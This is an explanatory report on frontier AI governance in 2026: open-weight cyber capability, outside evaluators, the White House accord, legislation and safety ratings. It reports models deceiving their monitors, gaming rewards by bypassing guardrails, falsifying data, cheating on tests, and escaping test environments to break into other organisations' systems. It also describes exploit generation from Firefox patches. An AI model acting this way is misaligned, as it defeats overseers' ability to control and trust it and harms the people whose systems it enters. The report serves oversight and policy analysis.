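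Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its findings support its own decision to restrict Mythos, but other evaluators have also found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 highly capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, break its instructions.

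*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the source code before users receive the update, and a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

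How much damage this has done is less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing a few weeks earlier that little had changed since the release of GLM-5.3. He had argued that even if Mythos had leaked in April, it would have accelerated existing risks without creating a disaster. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. He largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it. He also notes that someone with the Firefox exploit must still get victims to visit a malicious website.

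The disclosures alone cannot settle the argument, because defenders also report flaws to fix them. And no one can monitor the private copies of GLM-5.3 to see how many people use it for attacks.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding the earliest hosted model that did as well as a given open-weight model and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists estimates for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated how many days open-weight models took to match earlier leading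 scores.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 for Ergo |

The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models at hacking by four to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that this gap had broadly held since July. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months before Kimi's weights became available. Neither model completed the hardest network.

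Estimates of the lag depend on the tests used. GLM-5.3 is level with the hosted models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, on Lee and Barry's index, but close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's two exploit tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. All these figures count from a hosted model's release, so the lag behind the strongest unreleased models is longer.

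A safeguard that only hosted models carry can keep an ability from determined attackers for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. A filter that stops every customer from writing a certain kind of exploit works well until an open-weight model can write it. Attackers can then use that model instead, often for less money. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

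Defenders can make good use of the lag between restricted and open-weight releases. Less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But someone must still write a fix for each flaw, and hospitals and factories must install it. The same few months would probably help less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine usually takes longer to make than a software patch. AISI warns that its hacking results don't show how long the lag is in other areas.

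A filter on a hosted model still has some value once an equivalent open-weight model exists. It stops people who lack the skill or hardware to run a very large model themselves, and it may expose an attacker who tries the hosted model first. But a developer cannot treat the filter as permanent protection if others will soon release open-weight models with the same ability.

### The case for open weights

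Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal computations, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. Anthropic and Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3 this thoroughly because Z.ai had published its weights, whereas Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's Astra. A developer could instead give selected researchers secure access to its weights. This would support much of the same work, but the developer would decide who could do it.

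Privacy is another advantage of open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers and send no patient records to an American or Chinese company. Contracts and secure servers reduce the risk of using a hosted model, but the hospital must still trust the supplier. Most hospitals don't need the newest flagship for this. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the performance of leading models within a year, so many organisations could keep their data private using models that lack frontier hacking skills.

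Open weights also keep prices down and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Competition harms safety, because several developers have made their promises depend on what rivals do. But customers are better off when they can leave an expensive or unreliable supplier, and restricting open models would protect the profits of the companies that most often warn about them.

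For governments, the strongest argument for open weights is independence, because no foreign official can switch off a model running in a national data centre. A country may still depend on others for chips and the next version. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that the supply of new weights can stop, although those already released will keep working.

Defenders may need open models too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when the guardrails of American models blocked its requests. A restricted release can serve such defenders only if the developer approves them in time. Lambert sees open models as providing balance because defenders who cannot get the best closed models can use them instead.

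These are good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for a model with a new and severe danger, because the developer cannot recall the weights if the model proves too dangerous, whereas an overly cautious hosted release only delays customers' access by some months. A sensible compromise is to offer such a model on the developer's servers first and publish the weights after defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but its safety evaluation with vetted partners lasted two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is long enough to find obvious faults in the model but not to repair much of the software it can attack.

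### Keeping a model inside the company

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think even a hosted release of their companies' strongest models would be too dangerous. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

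They gave two technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing their guardrails. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree. But their account fits what the companies have published. OpenAI found that Astra could shape its written reasoning on request, and Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

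One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them directly and protect the public from faults that appear only when millions of people use a model. The company could still share some of the benefits. For example, if its mathematicians used an unreleased model to prove a theorem, the company could publish the proof without releasing the model.

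Withholding a model does much less to reduce the dangers the employees described. A model that deceives its monitors can do so in a company laboratory, where it may have access to valuable code and powerful computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased models in a test. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that the attack involved independently finding new vulnerabilities. An unreleased model can also speed up the development of its successor, and someone could steal its weights.

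Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited its delay to pretraining. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's reply addresses the worry about releasing models too early, but not about using them internally.

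Secrecy also adds risk because customers and independent researchers, who often find faults that a developer missed, cannot test the model. The company's leaders would have sole control of a powerful tool and decide which problems it worked on. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some of those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety. If those fears are justified, withholding a model leaves it with people these employees distrust.

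## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

A developer decides whether outsiders may examine a model it keeps for its own staff, and usually whether they may test a model before release. Outside evaluators work by agreement with the company, which chooses what they see and for how long. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave a few evaluators access close to an employee's, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Laws in California, New York and the European Union go further because they are mandatory, but most of their requirements concern documentation and reporting.

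### Testing before a release

AISI and CAISI test models for the British and American governments, while METR and Apollo Research are private organisations. None of the four can make a developer hand over a model.

CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials told CGTN (2026) that the partnerships were based on Biden-era agreements, which the Trump administration had renegotiated. A voluntary framework followed in August. Under it, a company can let the government test an advanced model as early as 30 days before launch (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

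Evaluators have had very different amounts of time for their work:

| Evaluator | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra, before release | 3 days |
| METR (one person) | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | 3 weeks |
| US government | Any model submitted under the August framework | Up to 30 days before release |
| METR | The pace of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |

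METR reports that its staff member found several new vulnerabilities during the three weeks, in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. An evaluator with only three days can run tests it has already built, but has little time to follow up a strange result.

Evaluators' access to a model matters as much as the time they have to test it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A model's reasoning can show whether it did poor work on purpose, so good behaviour from GPT-5 in this kind of test is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from Claude.

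Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside evaluators of hacking ability receive models with reduced safeguards. The reduced safeguards make the tests more accurate but also more dangerous, because the tests reward a model for persisting and working around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic now sets security practices for partners who run such tests with their own tools.

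Evaluators with a limited number of requests can miss rare behaviour. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at one task. An evaluator allowed only 100 attempts would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰), and one allowed 1,000 attempts about an 82% chance. Rare faults matter in a model that handles millions of tasks. Finding no faults therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts it made.

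Data retention is harder to settle. If the developer keeps the evaluators' questions, it can train the next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the test loses its value. A government tester may also be unable to send classified questions to a developer that keeps them. But a developer that deletes everything can't study the model's failures or investigate an escape. Separate storage that the training teams cannot open would meet most of these concerns.

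Developers usually have some control over what an evaluator publishes. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of these removals affected METR's conclusions. METR also restricts information internally. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

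### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

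Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The arrangement with Accenture involves the most money, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, also helped Meta test Muse Spark.

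Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had begun the work in August, before Amodei's commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

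METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason. METR was free to say that the cuts had happened and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. The public still has to rely on METR's judgment for the central finding, but no longer on Anthropic's.

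Companies do not always make such redactions. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

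The objection about authority is correct. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can issue orders, while METR can only publish. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. The charge of dependence is weaker on the evidence so far, because METR has published a finding that an evaluator seeking only to please the company would have left out. When it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

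Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may find independence harder because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a joint programme on this scale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic admits nobody has yet settled how to fund outside evaluations, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

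OpenAI has made a similar promise about outside safety monitors. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but that study covered only one month, a much smaller commitment than hosting a permanent team with office space and system access.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. The two-page document calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

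- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

This closely resembles the three lines of defence used in banks, with the outside auditor added. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. At the launch, the vice president likewise stressed that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

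The government became more demanding within two weeks. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action by a new White House task force, which told the companies to report such behaviour and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

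The accord contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the task force and the six companies agreed on dates in early December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when |
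| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The accord also accepts either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", though the jobs require different skills. An auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do, while an evaluator finds out what a model can do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses its own auditor, without a common standard for the audit, can choose a lenient one.

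The board committee may be the most useful part. OpenAI already has one, and Anthropic has its Trust. At Google, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks name no such committee, directors independent of management would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor. But the companies have only agreed to "aim" for a first meeting.

### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The table describes the two American laws as signed, with the amendments agreed for New York. The European column combines the Act with its code of practice.

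| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Largely the same developers | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to the Commission; publish a summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
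| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on severe risks; anonymous channel | No section of its own | General EU whistleblower law |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California caps the fine for one violation at a fixed amount, equal to 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that its full duties cover. The European cap is 3% of yearly revenue for any company with revenue above €500 million, so it grows with the company. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit would probably cost a large American developer more than California's fines could.

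The Californian framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds, which may have several tiers according to the text METR quotes, and how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so state officials can learn something about a model that the public never sees. With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a report that covers, among other things, how far outside evaluators took part, although the developer doesn't have to invite any.

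The European code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless they cannot find anyone suitable or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

Under California's narrow definition of an incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, though it is debatable whether the agents did that. The European code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report one.

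California law forbids retaliation against employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on a product team may not be covered. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected warnings. It is unclear whether it would have protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over contact with METR.

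### The code's signatories and the Commission's inquiries

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. According to the Commission's list of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that offer their models in Europe without signing must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

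The Commission's first big test concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission had asked both companies about their containment and testing and planned to open formal investigations as soon as December. The Commission had not announced a finding against either company.

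The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Commission may lack the power to act, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the main training run. If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules would not cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026, which happened during tests. The exemption makes sense for a small university experiment, but much less for a test in which a model could break into someone else's servers.

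### Who decides and who must be told

None of these laws specifies which executive may approve a model. California requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can rewrite it as long as it publishes any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, for example, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

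A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules may make weaker promises, because its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will" and judgements to numerical limits. Several developers loosened their frameworks in 2026, which is consistent with this, but OpenAI and Google had started loosening theirs earlier, and competition explains the changes at least as well.

The European code requires measurable risk tiers to prevent vagueness. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for "acceptable". xAI's framework of June 2026, which follows the code, has no numerical limits. How well the code prevents vagueness depends largely on whether the Commission sends such documents back.

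New York came closest to limiting a developer's decision to release a model. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. A court could have used the ban to overrule a chief executive, whereas a duty to publish only lets it punish a company for failing to publish or for making false statements.

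The European Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, much as China's regulator can suspend a public chatbot. This power mostly applies after release, and withdrawal would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop a flagship model, Fable 5, without any AI safety law. A safety law with a published standard and a right of appeal would give officials less freedom than export controls do, and would give companies more warning.

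Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. If embedded evaluators were compulsory, Anthropic could no longer dismiss METR. Speed limits would go further by taking away executives' power to decide how soon to use a new model to build the next one.

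## How safety ratings of developers are made and what they show

The new laws require developers to publish a lot about their safety work, but few customers or legislators have time to read it all. Several organisations read these documents and turn them into scores, including the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The Index gives a reasonable picture of which companies organise and document their safety work better. But small differences between scores mean little, and customers can't judge from the grades how safe a current model is.

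### How the Index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They read policies, system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
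| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection of refusals against retraining, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for AI that matches or exceeds people, monitoring of internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
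| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, stance on regulation |

Seven outside experts graded the companies. Each expert graded the domains in their own field, giving every company one letter per domain. A written scale described each letter. In governance, for example, an F meant "no credible accountability framework". The reviewers decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

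| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
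| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The companies scored lowest on existential safety. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. On risk assessment, the reviewers also objected that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review.

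### From letters to scores

On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

Rounding can explain the difference. Suppose three reviewers grade Anthropic's safety framework. One gives most weight to its detailed threat models and awards a B (3.0). The other two care more about the withdrawn promise to pause and award a B− (2.7). The average is 2.8, which the scorecard shows as a B−, a tenth of a point lower. If the institute always rounds down, Anthropic's six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The reviewers' weights affect the result earlier, when each reviewer chooses a letter.

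The other scores fit this explanation, since all nine are 0.06 to 0.31 higher than the average of the company's letters. The overall letters are also rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would move up a grade and only Mistral would fail. One of the institute's main findings, that the three failing companies come from three continents, therefore depends on how it rounds the scores.

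OpenAI's fall from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 is not evidence that the company became less safe. Its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, just crossing the line at 2.3. Even if all seven reviewers had graded every domain, lowering four of their 42 grades by one step would have been enough to account for the drop. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use. Its full report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

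Larger changes in score deserve more attention. xAI scored 1.23 in the institute's July 2025 edition, and its score fell by almost half over the next year. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the same edition and has almost the same score now, although it has since withdrawn its promise to pause. An overall score can hide an important change in one domain if grades in other domains offset it.

### Objections and replies

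According to Axios, the institute that publishes the ratings has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI. A strict panel would tend to lower every company's grade, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades. But the choice of indicators can affect the ranking too. Companies get credit when their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk, which disadvantages companies whose leaders sincerely believe the danger is small.

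Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are especially open to this objection. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This second indicator measures agreement with a policy more than safety practice. If all ten indicators counted equally, full marks on these two would add at most 0.14 to a company's overall score. That is much less than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it could determine the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither.

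The institute chose outside reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it published the evidence they saw, so anyone who disagrees can check the facts and regrade the companies. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's average.

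Another problem is that the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. A company that doesn't answer loses points directly, and reviewers may also count the resulting gaps in evidence against it. Companies with good answers are probably also more willing to respond. But answering was clearly not enough to earn a good rating, because Z.ai still got an F in three domains and finished barely ahead of Alibaba.

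The institute also cannot verify what companies say. Its evidence sheet describes Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own answer. Even an honest company can be wrong about its own safeguards. The reviewers could not have known about the long gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which the company disclosed in August.

The institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It does not grade the protection of model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it. A company that had excellent security but published little would do badly in the Index.

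A company's conduct counts towards its grades once it becomes public. xAI failed in current harms largely because Grok made sexual images of real people, and lawsuits over suicide and self-harm counted against OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But reviewers choose their own weights, so they count conduct unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, citing a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used. Anthropic still received the highest grade in current harms.

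Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that use an open-weight model can build in their own safety controls. One indicator, whether a model's refusals are protected against retraining, is certainly harder for an open-weight developer to satisfy. But with equal weighting, full marks on that indicator would raise Mistral's score by only about 0.08, and it would still be in last place. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models.

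Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, cautioned Krishan against concluding from the ranking that closed models do better than open ones or that American companies do better than Chinese ones. xAI, an American company with hosted models, scored close to DeepSeek. Tegmark said the top three companies might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest.

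### Other ratings of the same companies

Stanford's transparency index measures only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they reveal about training data, computing power, the model itself and its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. METR's comparison of safety frameworks gives no scores.

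The Stanford scores in the table come from AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, except xAI's, which is from Wan and colleagues.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stanford index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | Yes |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 | Yes |
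| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not scored | No |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | No |
| Amazon | Not graded | 39 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not scored | Yes |

Eight companies have both scores, and the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (identical rankings would give 1). Anthropic comes first in both. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for Stanford generally scored higher, but the researchers prepared Anthropic's report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

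Mistral is near the bottom of both rankings, even though developers of open models tended to do better than others in the Stanford index. This weakens its complaint. But publishing weights does not guarantee other disclosures. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta, which have both published weights, "quite opaque".

The ratings differ most for DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight developers in Stanford's rating and seventh in the AI Safety Index. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek publishes technical papers about its models but no safety framework or whistleblowing policy. Meta's Stanford score roughly halved in 2025, but its place in the AI Safety Index rose from sixth to fourth in 2026. Stanford assessed Llama 4, while the Future of Life Institute assessed Muse Spark, which had a much fuller safety report.

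xAI shows why a list of policies is not a rating. METR counts its framework, but the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D for safety frameworks because nobody outside could tell who made decisions under it.

The research organisation SaferAI uses a much stricter standard for the same kind of document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 51%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first but gave its framework a B−.

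The two results are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. They differ mostly because the two ratings set different standards for what counts as good. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also warn that they assessed whether commitments exist, not their quality, and that companies may not follow their own documents.

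A newer kind of rating tests the models' behaviour directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests measure conduct more than disclosure, but they can't show whether anyone at the company would stop a dangerous release.

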